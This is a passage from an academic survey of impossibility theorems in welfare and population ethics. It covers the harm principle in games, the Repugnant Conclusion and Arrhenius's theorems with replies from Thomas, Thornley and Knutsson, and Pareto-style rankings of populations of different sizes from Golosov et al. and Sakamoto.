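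Their reply works for a rule against doing harm, since such a rule also distinguishes between options in the same society. But the theorem may not count against the rule. It proves only that in some cases everyone would be better off if the agent ignored the distinction, and the gain may be tiny. People who think an agent should not do harm may be willing to forgo that gain.

### Where avoiding harm and unanimity agree

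Hargreaves Heap and Ismail reach a much more favourable result by applying the harm principle to what individuals do in a game. One of their examples is the prisoners' dilemma, with Row's payoff listed first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so self-interested players end up with 2 each when they could have had 3.

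In Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's version, play begins at one of the four outcomes, the baseline. The players take turns, and each may change her own action, stay at the current outcome, or pass. An outcome takes effect when two players stay at it. If everyone passes in succession, the baseline takes effect. A player may stay at an outcome only if nobody else is worse off there than at the baseline. If she stays, that outcome becomes the new baseline. A limit on repeating actions ensures that the game ends. If players look ahead and choose what is best for them within these rules, the result is a no-harm equilibrium.

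Suppose both players are defecting. Row switches to cooperating, which gives her 1 and Column 4. Column would like to stay there but may not, because Row had 2 at the baseline. Column's best move is to cooperate as well, which gives each player 3. Row might then want to defect and get 4, but she could not stay there because Column would have only 1. Both therefore stay at 3. Row could foresee this, so it was worth cooperating first.

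Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that a no-harm equilibrium exists from any starting point and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose the players were about to settle on one outcome although another was better for all of them. They could reach the better outcome by changing their actions one at a time. This would not break the rule, because they would not stay at any outcome along the way. Nobody could stop them partway at an outcome that harmed someone else. Players who look ahead would therefore not settle for the worse outcome.

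Without foresight, the rule against harm would not be enough to stop both players from ending up worse off. In another of their examples, the players start with 2 each. Column moves to an outcome worth 0 to Row and 3 to Column, and Row foolishly stays there, which harms only herself but makes her 0 part of the baseline. Column can later stay at an outcome worth 1 to Row and 0 to Column, since Row gains relative to that baseline. If Row stays too, both end up worse off than at the start, although neither has harmed the other by the standard that applied at the time.

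An efficient outcome can be unfair here. If the prisoners' dilemma starts with Row defecting and Column cooperating, the players stay there, with 4 for Row and 1 for Column, because any other outcome would harm Row. The order of play can also change the outcome. In a game for three players who start with payoffs of 3, 1 and 2, they end with 8, 8 and 4 if the first player begins, but 7, 5 and 8 if the third does.

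This result is consistent with Sen's theorem and with Mariotti and Veneziani's, because those concern a ranking for society, whereas Hargreaves Heap and Ismail restrict what individuals may do from a given baseline. They also count any fall in a player's payoff as harm, even when the cause is psychological. If nobody is reading the book at the start, their rule forbids Lewd to read it because Prude would mind, while Sen's condition would let Lewd decide.

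Mill would have denied that Prude's displeasure was a harm. He distinguished people's interests from their preferences, and thought a person may act in ways that others dislike as long as he does not damage their interests. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, turns this into a test for changes. A change passes if some group of people prefers it and the interests of everyone outside the group are provided for at least as well as before. Every Pareto improvement passes, since the group can be everyone. Mill believed other changes would pass too, including some that most people oppose.

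Green proves that under certain conditions only Pareto improvements pass. The main conditions concern how people's preferences relate to their interests. If nobody else's interests are at stake, people prefer whatever serves their own. They are also non-paternalistic, meaning that a person doesn't object to a change if it does not damage her interests and everyone else favours it or is indifferent. When only one person is outside the group, non-paternalism is enough, because she has no ground for objecting.

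With more people outside the group, each might object only because the others do. In Green's example, four people disagree about how high to set a policy. Two want it higher although a lower setting is in their interest, and the other two want it lower although a higher setting is in theirs. Raising it passes Mill's test, because the first two want it and it serves the interests of the others. Lowering it passes for the same reason with the pairs swapped, so a change and its reversal both pass, as can happen under the Kaldor test.

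To rule out such cases, Green assumes, among other things, that everyone's interests can vary independently and that how people trade off some individuals' interests does not depend on how others are faring. Green also assumes that people agree about how much a change matters to a given person, for instance whether moving from a hovel to a cottage does more for her than moving from a mansion to a palace. Another example shows that the two tests can coincide without some of these assumptions, so the assumptions are sufficient but not all necessary.

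Green's conditions exclude Prude. If Lewd wants to read the book and doing so does not damage Prude's interests, a non-paternalistic Prude would not object. Sen allowed people to have any preferences, and Green makes Mill's principle agree with unanimity by giving up that assumption.

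## Impossibility theorems about the value of populations

The rules in the previous section combine the interests of a fixed set of people, but many decisions change how many people will live and who they will be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit looked for a principle for ranking the outcomes of such decisions, and found that a few plausible judgements led to a conclusion he could not accept.

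### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit's argument compares three populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* illustrates them with blocks, which could stand for these numbers:

| | First 1,000 people | Second 1,000 people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 each | 50 each | 150,000 | 75 |
| B | 80 each | 80 each | 160,000 | 80 |

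A+ is A with another thousand people added, all with good lives, so it seems no worse than A. B has the same people as A+, with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. It follows that B is not worse than A, and if every two populations can be compared, B is better than A.

One can then repeat the argument starting from B. Each round doubles the population by adding people at half the current welfare level, then moves everyone to 80 percent of the current level. After 21 rounds there are about 2.1 billion people with welfare of 0.92 each, and the argument implies that this population is better than the original thousand at 100. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius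 (2017), in *Précis Population Ethics*, gives a less extreme version involving climate change, contrasting a future of ten billion people per generation who live hard, short lives with one of a billion people who live long and well.

The step from A to A+ harms nobody. The step from A+ to B lowers the welfare of each of the first thousand people by 20. B is better than A+ only if the second thousand people's gains make up for these losses, so the paradox already depends on compensation.

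Ranking populations by total welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the total welfare of enough lives at 0.92 will exceed any fixed total. Ranking them by average welfare avoids it, since A+ has a lower average than A, but can place adding a miserable person above adding people with positive welfare. If ten people have welfare of 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 75. This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, according to which, for any number of lives with negative welfare, there are situations in which adding them would be better than adding some number of lives with positive welfare.

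Other formulas have the same problem. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, say 5, from each person's welfare before adding up. The 2.1 billion people at 0.92 then count against an outcome, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But a hundred people at 4 count for −100, while one person at −10 counts for −15, so the theory ranks adding the miserable person above adding the hundred. Variable-value theories make each extra good life worth less than the one before, so that the total value of good lives never passes a limit. Yew-Kwang Ng's version also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. And if the badness of miserable lives has no such limit, a population of a million happy people and one unhappy person becomes bad overall when multiplied enough times.

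### A theorem with four conditions

Perhaps a cleverer formula would avoid all these results. Gustaf Arrhenius has published six theorems meant to show that none can. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of all six, and the second is the easiest to follow. It has four conditions:

- **Quality:** Some number of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people with barely good lives.
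- **Inequality Aversion:** Take any high, middle and low welfare level, and any number of people at the high level. There is some number of people at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
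- **Dominance Addition:** Making everyone better off while also adding people with good lives does not make a population worse.

Quality rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a thousand people at 100 are enough to satisfy it, when a barely good life has welfare of 3. The proof compares four populations:

| | First group (1,000 people) | Second group (999,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 100 each | do not exist |
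| F | 101 each | 1 each |
| G | 2 each | 2 each |
| H | 3 each | 3 each |

Dominance Addition implies that F is not worse than E, because the first group is better off and the new people have good lives. Inequality Aversion implies that G is at least as good as F, assuming 999,000 people are enough (if not, the example can use more). Egalitarian Dominance implies that H is better than G, and therefore better than F. But Quality implies that E is at least as good as H. So E is better than F, which contradicts Dominance Addition.

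The usual theories avoid the contradiction by violating different conditions. Ranking populations by total welfare violates Quality. Ranking them by average welfare violates Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 in E to 1.1 in F. A critical-level theory with a level of 5 also violates Dominance Addition. Rejecting Inequality Aversion means holding that no number of small gains could make up for the loss of 99 per person in the first group between F and G.

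Dominance Addition is probably the weakest of the four. It looks obvious to people who think that adding good lives never makes an outcome worse, but others blame the Mere Addition Paradox on that assumption. They think that adding 999,000 drab lives can make a population worse, and they have no particular reason to believe that one extra unit for each of a thousand people always makes up for this.

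### The sixth theorem

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) replaces Dominance Addition and weakens the other demanding conditions. It no longer requires a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which some philosophers accept, but only to avoid something close to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This says that for any population with excellent lives, and any number of people with wretched lives, there is a better population made up of those wretched people and others whose lives are barely good. For example, the total view ranks a thousand people at −100 together with 300,000 people at 1 above a thousand people at 100, because total welfare is 200,000 in the first population and 100,000 in the second.

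This sixth theorem, which Arrhenius considers his strongest, has five conditions. One is Egalitarian Dominance. Informally, the others are:

- **Non-Elitism:** If one person loses slightly, raising enough worse-off people to her new level makes up for it.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** If one person loses slightly, however badly off she is, raising enough other people from barely good to excellent lives makes up for it.
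- **Weak Non-Sadism:** Some number of miserable lives is so bad that adding them is never better than adding people with good lives, however many.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** For some number of wretched lives, adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding the wretched ones together with any number of barely good ones.

The proof again builds a chain, starting with some excellent lives and a large background population at level 3. It lowers a few of the background people to a wretched level in slight steps, and for each step it raises enough of the others to excellent lives. General Non-Extreme Priority implies that the result is at least as good. Weak Non-Sadism implies that replacing the wretched people with a vast number of people at level 1 is also at least as good. Applying Non-Elitism many times then allows everyone to move to level 2, and Egalitarian Dominance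 implies that it is better still for everyone to be at level 3. So adding enough people at level 3 to the background population is better than adding the excellent lives. A further round of exchanges gives some of these extra people wretched lives and others excellent ones, which produces a case that Weak Quality Addition forbids.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of this last step. The proof needs a slightly stronger form of Weak Quality Addition, which fixes the number of wretched lives before one chooses the background population. The stronger condition is hardly less plausible, and the theorem holds with it.

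The earlier paper *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) states its result in a slightly different form. It shows that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. No such ranking can therefore satisfy all six requirements, which are to meet each condition and avoid each conclusion.

Arrhenius points out that the sixth theorem would hold even if we knew everyone's welfare on a ratio scale, so better measurement would not help. Each condition compares populations that are alike in other respects, so the theorem applies to anyone who thinks that welfare matters when other things are equal, including people who think other things matter too. Peter Eckersley later used these theorems to argue about the objectives given to AI systems.

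### Options that are all wrong

All these proofs assume that "at least as good as" is transitive. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject this assumption, and without it one can keep every condition. Someone could also refuse to rank populations at all, since an agent mainly needs to know what it may do. In *The Paradoxes Of Future Generations And Normative Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) concluded that the paradoxes do not disappear in theories about what people ought to do.

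The first section described the form of his argument, in which conditions pass wrongness from one option to another. The four populations above can illustrate it. Suppose an agent must choose between E, F, G and H, and read each condition as a rule about choices:

1. Choosing G is wrong, because H has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
2. If choosing G is wrong, so is choosing F, because G is F with the inequality removed.
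3. If choosing F is wrong, so is choosing E, because F has better lives for the first group and further good lives besides.
4. If choosing E is wrong, so is choosing H, because E has excellent lives and H only barely good ones.

Every option is now wrong. Nothing in the argument ranks the four populations, so giving up transitivity doesn't help.

A defender could limit the rules to choices between two options, arguing that a third option can change what is permissible, as in Parfit's example of the woman deciding whether to have a child. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't settle which of the four options are permissible when all are available. If any of them is permissible, at least one of the four rules must fail in that choice, and the defender should be able to explain why.

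### Where compensation enters

Several conditions assume that gains to some people make up for losses to others. One of these in the table is Quantity, from Arrhenius's first theorem, which conflicts with Quality and Egalitarian Dominance.

| Condition | Loss | What makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | everyone is slightly less well off | enough additional people with good lives |
| Inequality Aversion | any number of well-off people lose any amount | gains, even tiny ones, to enough worse-off people |
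| Non-Elitism | one person loses slightly | gains to enough worse-off people |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | one person loses slightly, however badly off she is | raising enough barely good lives to excellent ones |
| Quality | excellent lives give way to barely good ones | nothing, however many barely good lives there are |

The last row conflicts with the others because small losses add up. If a slight loss is one unit of welfare, 103 applications of General Non-Extreme Priority lower a person's welfare from 3 to −100. Someone who agrees that each one-unit loss is worth accepting for enough excellent lives has in effect agreed that excellent lives can make up for a wretched one.

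Knutsson (2024) holds that no amount of happiness for some people can make up for misery in others. He notes that Arrhenius's last four theorems include conditions that assume it can. He thinks a good theory should violate those conditions, so he doesn't regard the theorems as an obstacle. He thinks the philosopher Clark Wolf came close to the right answer in the 1990s by ranking outcomes first by how much misery they contain, then using other principles to decide between outcomes that contain the same amount.

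Rejecting this trade removes much of the theorems' force, because General Non-Extreme Priority is far from obvious to someone who thinks suffering has priority. But it does not affect the first two theorems. Nobody in E, F, G or H is miserable, so Wolf's first criterion ranks them equally and the tie-breaking principles have to rank them. The second theorem applies to those principles.

Knutsson avoids the first two theorems by denying that positive welfare exists. He thinks a life can be free of suffering but no better than that, so lives at welfare levels 3 or 100 are impossible and the conditions have nothing to apply to. He finds a similar idea in Christoph Fehige, who compared a person whose every desire is satisfied to a full barrel. A frustrated desire takes out a glass of water, but nothing could make the barrel more than full. Knutsson also observes that when philosophers describe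 a life with low positive welfare, they often mention an illness, a bad start or scarce resources, so people may be responding to those ills rather than to a lack of happiness.

If no life is better than neutral, adding people never improves an outcome and the best population is an empty one. A world of ten billion delighted people who each have one headache would be worse than a lifeless world. Having children would also be hard to justify. Knutsson accepts the conclusions about empty populations and procreation, and says that people who reject them are relying on intuitions he does not share. His reply is fair but limited, since most people will be more confident that some lives are good than they are in any of the theorems' conditions.

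His view also does not eliminate compensation altogether. To rank outcomes by how much misery they contain, one must compare one person's agony with many people's headaches. If one adds the ills up, relieving enough headaches makes up for one person's agony. A theory that also rejects this kind of compensation needs some other way of comparing ills.

### The small-steps assumption

Applying General Non-Extreme Priority 103 times works only because about a hundred slight losses separate a good life from a wretched one. Arrhenius assumes more generally that one can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps, an assumption now called Finite Fine-Grainedness. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, Thornley argues that all six theorems depend on this assumption, either for their proofs or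 for the plausibility of their conditions. He builds on earlier work by Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson.

A case by Roger Crisp shows how it could be false. A soul in heaven may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster which feels mild pleasure and never gets bored. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life better by the same small amount, but that it never becomes as good as Haydn's.

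One can represent this by giving each life two numbers, one for higher goods such as autonomy, love and meaning, and one for lower goods such as bodily pleasure. The life with the higher first number is better, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. If Haydn's life is (10, 50), an oyster's life of (0, 1,000,000) is worse, and no increase in the oyster's second number would change that. Adding each number separately across a population gives a theory that Thornley calls Lexical Totalism.

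Under Lexical Totalism, a slight loss affects only lower goods, so no series of slight losses takes away a higher good. Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority therefore no longer lead from an excellent life to a wretched one. The theory satisfies all the conditions of the first, fourth, fifth and sixth theorems, which shows that those proofs fail without the small-steps assumption. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as long as barely good lives contain no higher goods, because no amount of lower goods outweighs a higher good.

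The second and third theorems are different, because Lexical Totalism violates Inequality Aversion. In Crisp's case, that condition requires that for any number of Haydns, there is some number of oysters, each living 99 years, for which it would be at least as good if everyone, including the Haydns, lived as an oyster for 100 years. Few people would insist on that. Arrhenius did not find the condition especially compelling on its own and derived it from Non-Elitism, but the derivation again uses small steps.

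Arrhenius had considered an objection about the structure of welfare. He replied that if there is always a further level between any two levels, one can pick out a finite series of levels that are as close together as one likes. This works if welfare resembles an ordinary number line. But if higher goods take priority over lower ones, every finite series from Haydn's life down to the oyster's contains at least one large drop.

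Such drops may not exist. Autonomy, love and meaning seem to come in degrees, and two lives that differ only slightly in one of them seem to differ only slightly in welfare. The same seems true of pain. Making one second of a life slightly more painful, or adding one slightly painful second, makes the life only a little worse, but enough such changes would turn any life into a very long life of torment.

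Thornley thinks the question is open. John Stuart Mill held that higher pleasures depend on different faculties from lower ones, and if so, there need not be any pleasures between them. Jacob Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, even if meaning comes in degrees. Carlson and James Griffin suggest that a very good life may need several goods together, so that losing the last trace of any one of them would make it much worse.

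Parfit once suggested that enough of the best days are better than any number of days with only muzak and potatoes. Arrhenius has shown that views like this have an awkward consequence, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose we can arrange days in a series from the best to those with only muzak and potatoes, so that neighbouring days differ by no more than a pinprick. Then the series includes two kinds of day that differ only marginally, yet some number of the first kind is better than any number of the second. Someone who thinks the quality of days drops suddenly at some point can deny that such a series exists, but would then have to explain where the drop occurs.

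### Thornley's theorem about risk

Thornley avoids the dispute by considering risk. Even if nothing lies between a life with autonomy and one without it, a person can have a 1 percent or a 2 percent chance of losing her autonomy. Expected welfare therefore changes in small steps even if welfare does not. Real choices about population are also always uncertain. Someone who has a child, for example, does not know how many grandchildren will follow.

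Thornley replaces Non-Elitism with Risky Non-Elitism, which requires only that some fixed increase in one person's risk of dropping to the next welfare level can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that level. The increase can be arbitrarily small, as long as some whole number of such increases adds up to certainty. Thornley suggests 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If a coin had that chance of landing heads, and someone had tossed it a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head so far would be less than 1 in 10<sup>73</sup>. He argues that enough benefits to others can surely make up for such a small increase in risk. He weakens General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way.

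The proof then adds the risks together. In an example with a larger increase, chosen to keep the numbers manageable, benefits to a thousand people make up for a one-in-a-million increase in one person's risk of losing her autonomy. Benefits to another thousand make up for the next one-in-a-million increase, and so on. After a million rounds, she is certain to lose her autonomy and a billion people have benefited. By transitivity, the final outcome is at least as good as the first, even if the others gain only a little pleasure. Similar steps restore General Non-Extreme Priority, so the original impossibility proof works again without the small-steps assumption. Thornley shows that one can repair the other five theorems in the same way.

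Lexical Totalism violates Risky Non-Elitism. Under Lexical Totalism, any chance of losing a higher good lowers the expected amount of higher goods, and no amount of a lower good such as pleasure can compensate for that loss. An agent following the theory would have to reject a 1-in-10<sup>100</sup> risk to one person's autonomy even if accepting it would give mild pleasure to everyone who will ever live. Since almost any action carries some such risk, lower goods would almost never affect a decision.

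The argument also applies outside population ethics. A rule may forbid causing a grave loss for any number of small benefits, yet allow a tiny risk of that loss for enough of them. If the rule treats equal increases in risk alike and ranks options transitively, it must also allow the loss itself for enough small benefits. The hard floors in Ruan's proposal would face the same problem.

A critic could reject the assumption that every increase in risk counts alike. Risky Non-Elitism has to hold whatever risk the person already faces. Someone might ignore a danger of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> but refuse to let the danger rise above one in a million, and would then reject the one tiny increase that crosses the limit. The limit looks arbitrary, since the increases just before and after it are the same size. But people do set such limits, and accepting one may be easier than refusing every risk.

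### What other critics give up

Those who accept Arrhenius's assumptions about welfare have to reject one of the listed conditions. In *Some Potential Loopholes for Welfarist Axiology*, Barta (2022) looks for counterexamples to two principles in the 2000 theorem, Addition and Dominance. He thinks the problem with Addition can be repaired but the one with Dominance is fatal to the proof. But without some principle of dominance, a theory need not rank a population above another of the same size in which everyone is worse off, and few people would give up that ranking to keep a judgement about very large populations.

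Moberger focuses on the third theorem's Quality Addition condition, which requires that adding enough excellent lives to any population be at least as good as adding any number of barely good ones. He thinks this condition is much less secure than the others, because total utilitarians reject it and their view has many defenders. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors declared that a satisfactory theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Moberger adds that the theorem's other four conditions together form an argument against Quality Addition. He also says that people may misjudge such cases because they cannot imagine very large numbers or have a distorted idea of what a barely good life is like.

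He also suggests that a condition might be nearly true. A condition that covers every possible population could fail in a few strange cases and still be reliable in ordinary ones, just as Newton's mechanics is false but predicts almost exactly how an apple falls. This would help a policymaker whose options resemble ordinary cases, although the theorems alone do not show which cases are exceptions.

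Giving up Quality Addition avoids the contradiction in the third theorem but not the one in the sixth. Giving extra weight to suffering, which Arrhenius mentions as a reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion, is not enough by itself to support that position. If enough excellent lives can make up for each slight loss to a badly off person, giving suffering more weight only raises the number of excellent lives required. Keeping Weak Quality Addition requires rejecting one of the sixth theorem's other conditions or its assumption about small steps.

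## The rule "no one is worse off" when populations differ

The Pareto principle compares two options person by person, so it gives no answer when someone exists under only one of them. For example, it cannot rank one person consuming two units of food against two people consuming one unit each. Economists need an answer because governments try to influence birth rates. France, for instance, spent 4.5 percent of its GDP on family policy in 2006. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) proposed two ways to extend the principle.

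The first, P-dominance, counts everyone who could ever exist, so the researcher has to supply a number for how well off each person is if she is never born. The second, A-dominance, is the extended Pareto principle from the first section. It counts only people who exist under both options.

A-dominance therefore produces the cycle that *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (Temkin, 1987) described. Its three populations were (2, 1, –), (1, –, 2) and (–, 2, 1), where a dash marks an absent person. Any two of them have only one person in common.

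### Absence as no loss

The idea behind A-dominance is attractive in many cases. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, imagines ten billion people at welfare level 1,000 who could settle another planet. In one plan, ten billion new people would live there at 800, and trade would raise the original people to 1,100. In the other, the same new people would live on a better planet at 1,100, but the original people would drop to 800. Temkin expects many people to think the first plan improves on the starting point and the second makes things worse. They may also agree with Jan Narveson that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

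But if the new people will exist either way, their interests count as much as anyone's, and the two plans seem equally good, even though one is better than the starting point and the other is worse.

Ignoring absent people also explains the odd verdict from the first section, that one person at 101 is better than a million people, including her, at 100. The other 999,999 would have had excellent lives, but they don't exist in the first outcome, so the rule doesn't count their absence as a loss.

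The same feature causes trouble when people are added. Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez (2019) object in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility* that A-dominance ignores existential harm, because it treats a larger population as an improvement whenever the existing people gain, no matter how bad the newcomers' lives are. The rule could count newcomers with bad lives as harmed, but this would not remove Temkin's circle, since everyone in it has a good life.

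### Why economists can still use the rule

Economists call an option A-efficient if no other feasible option A-dominates it. When the feasible options A-dominate one another in a circle, none of them is A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues (2006) acknowledge this but point out that an A-efficient option almost always exists in their models.

This is because their models begin with a founding generation that exists whatever happens. Suppose one option gives the founders a higher total utility than any other. Every alternative then makes at least one founder worse off, and since the founders exist under all the options, no alternative can beat it. If several options tie for the founders' highest total utility, a circle can arise among them. The supplement to the 2007 article shows that an arbitrarily small change in the founders' preferences breaks the tie. Temkin's example has no founders,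 since nobody exists in all three populations.

In one example, a parent has 100 units to spend. Each child costs 24 to raise, and the parent and children consume whatever is left. The parent's utility is the sum of the square roots of each person's consumption.

| Children | Consumption per person | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 12.5 |

The parent likes having two children best, so that option is A-efficient. Having one child is also A-efficient, because any two-child option that the parent prefers to having one leaves the first child with less than 38.

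This result depends on who counts as the same person. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues describe a couple who have one child, Alex, in November 2018. If "Alex" means their first child, whenever born, then Alex would exist in a two-child family and could object to sharing. But a child conceived a month earlier or later would plausibly be someone else. If so, the couple could have had two children at other times, and the Alex born in November would not exist to object. In the table, the two-child option would then beat the one-child option. Pérez-Nievas and colleagues prove more generally that if potential people are identified by their dates of birth and parents can choose those dates freely, only the founder's favourite option is A-efficient.

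The choice between the two extensions also affects policy. The supplement describes an economy in which everyone's consumption pollutes. If everyone in a generation has the same welfare, only one population size is A-efficient, and reaching it requires a tax on children as well as on consumption. A larger population can be P-efficient, because preventing the birth of someone who would have a good life counts as a loss to that person. Some of these larger populations would require a subsidy for children instead of a tax.

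### Sakamoto's first theorem

Temkin's circle may arise only because each comparison depends on one person, so Sakamoto requires near unanimity within a group of potential people. One option is better than another if all but one of the group exist under both and are better off under the first, and the remaining person does not prefer the second. If that person is absent from either option, they count as having no preference. The principle has to hold for only one group size, which can be any number above one.

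Sakamoto proves that even this principle conflicts with acyclicity. For three people the chain is as follows, arranged so that each row is better than the one above it:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | |
| Row 2 | absent | 4 | 2 | Person 1 disappears, the others gain 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Person 1 returns, the others gain 1 |
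| Row 4 | 2 | absent | 4 | Person 2 disappears, the others gain 1 |
| Row 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Person 2 returns, the others gain 1 |
| Row 6 | 4 | 2 | absent | Person 3 disappears, the others gain 1 |
| Row 1 again | 5 | 3 | 1 | Person 3 returns, the others gain 1 |

No one who exists in two successive rows is worse off in the second. But each person who reaches 5 disappears in the next row and returns at 1 in the row after that. Neither comparison counts her loss of 4, because she doesn't exist in the middle row.

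For a group of *n* people, the argument needs 2*n* populations. In a group of a million, 999,999 people would favour each step. The lives need not be poor, since adding 100 to every number leaves the argument unchanged. The differences can also be arbitrarily small. The argument therefore still works if very good lives are better than non-existence and very bad ones are worse, as long as the comparison has no answer for some range in between. Sakamoto thinks this range is wide, because people disagree so much about which lives are worth living.

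An impartial agent reaches the contradiction sooner, at row 3. Rows 1 and 3 each contain one person at 1, one at 3 and one at 5, so they should be equally good. But row 3 is better than row 2, which is better than row 1.

Sakamoto regards the near-unanimity principle as a modest requirement, but under it, the disappearance of someone at welfare level 5 does not count as a loss. This is especially hard to accept in Sakamoto's own example of a traffic or health policy that changes how many people die. Someone who dies in a road accident has lived, and the accident made her life worse. She should be included in the comparison, at a lower welfare level. If she were treated as absent, her death would not count as a loss. The principle is more plausible for people who are never born.

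### Sakamoto's second theorem

Sakamoto's second principle is more cautious, since it only identifies when two options are equally good. It treats them as equally good if all but one of a group are exactly as well off under one option as under the other, and the last person prefers neither, perhaps because she is absent from one of them. This is close to Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral.

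The second theorem shows that this principle conflicts with two others. One is the ordinary Pareto principle. The other is that if A is exactly as good as B, and B as C, then A is exactly as good as C. Consider these populations:

1. (10, 10, 10)
2. (–, 10, 10)
3. (20, 10, 10)
4. (20, –, 10)
5. (20, 20, 10)
6. (20, 20, –)
7. (20, 20, 20)

Each outcome in the sequence is as good as the next, since only one person is added or removed and the others stay as they were. So the first outcome is as good as the last, even though everyone has twice the welfare in the last.

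One could deny that being equally good is transitive. Sakamoto mentions a case from R. Duncan Luce, in which a coffee drinker cannot taste a tiny amount of added sugar but can taste thousands of such additions together. But that case depends on differences too small to notice, whereas the argument here would be the same even if the numbers jumped from 10 to 1,000.

A better reply is that a population with an added happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the original. Populations 1 and 3 could then both be unranked against population 2, while population 3 is better than population 1. This reply gives up Sakamoto's principle but keeps much of its appeal.

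### Lives that cannot be compared

The proof of the first theorem uses only one fact about non-existence, that a person cannot rank it against her welfare levels. The proof would also work for anything else she cannot rank against them, so Sakamoto applies it to people with incomplete preferences.

Suppose a person cannot say whether she would rather be a scholar or an artist, though she would prefer more success in either career. She moves up through three levels of success as a scholar, switches to the lowest level as an artist, moves up through three levels again, and switches back to the lowest level as a scholar. She has no objection to either switch. Now suppose three such people follow this route from different starting points, so that exactly one of them switches at each step. Every step makes two people better off and leaves the third with no preference, but after six steps all three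 are back where they began.

The three columns can also be parts of a single life, such as education, health and housing in another of Sakamoto's examples. A planner can rank London flats by size, and Boston flats too, but can't rank a flat in one city against a slightly larger one in the other. The planner has similar difficulty comparing degrees in two kinds of engineering, or poor eyesight with a stiff neck. If the planner prefers any life that is better in two respects and not comparable in the third, the ranking forms a cycle again. Assigning a value to non-existence would not help, because nobody's existence depends on the choice.

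### Ways out

One could restrict the Pareto principle to populations of equal size. This blocks Sakamoto's chain, which alternates between three people and two, but not Temkin's, in which every population has two people. To block Temkin's chain as well, a defender of A-dominance would have to compare only options containing exactly the same people. Under either restriction, the principle no longer helps with choices about how many people there will be.

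Another solution is to give non-existence a fixed value, say 5. Person 1 would then object to returning at level 1 in row 3, which would break the circle. But a million people at 4.9 would be worse than one of them alone at 5, because the absent people also count as having 5. A lower value makes such verdicts less troubling. Sakamoto objects that a vast population barely above a low value would then beat a small, happy one, but this follows only if one also adds up people's welfare, which the Pareto principle does not require. The more direct problem with a low value is that never being born becomes a loss for anyone whose life would have been good, so each such person can block an option that leaves her out.

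The value could instead depend on whether each person would prefer to exist, but nobody knows the preferences of people who may never be born. Sakamoto adds that this approach would favour removing a rich person who wishes she did not exist but keeping a very poor person who is glad to be alive. It also gives little guidance about population size. In one example from Golosov and colleagues, where a child's life is better than not being born, every number of children from the parent's preferred number up to the maximum is P-efficient.

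Applied economists often avoid the conflict by assuming that parents and children have the same preferences. Sakamoto considers this the approach furthest from the spirit of the Pareto principle, which is supposed to respect people's differing preferences.

*In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta 2014) suggests settling in advance whose welfare has priority, whether that of the people who actually exist, those who will exist in whichever outcome comes first, or those whose identity is already determined. Horta argues that such principles can respect concern for particular people without giving up transitivity. But the verdict may depend on which outcome is actual, and an agent deciding whom to create is also deciding who will actually exist.

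One can also accept the circle, but by 2014 Temkin thought his earlier rejection of transitivity was too strong. He now treats transitivity as one of several attractive premises that cannot all be true, and says he does not know which to give up.

Finally, a person's absence from one of two options could act as a veto, leaving some pairs of options unranked even when everyone else prefers the same one. Sakamoto proves that such vetoes are unavoidable if a ranking is acyclic, treats people alike and does not compare welfare between people. Each person must then be able to block either changes in which she disappears or changes in which she appears, even if everyone else gains. Sakamoto concludes that the ranking would give almost no guidance about population.

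This seems too pessimistic, because one of the two vetoes is enough. Suppose a person's disappearance blocks a change but her arrival does not. Then no chain of improvements can return to its starting point, because people can join but never leave. The rule also no longer ranks one person at 101 above a million at 100. But it must count a change as an improvement whenever everyone already there gains, however many people are added. If it requires the newcomers to have good lives, it implies something very close to Dominance Addition, and so is subject to the second of Arrhenius's theorems.

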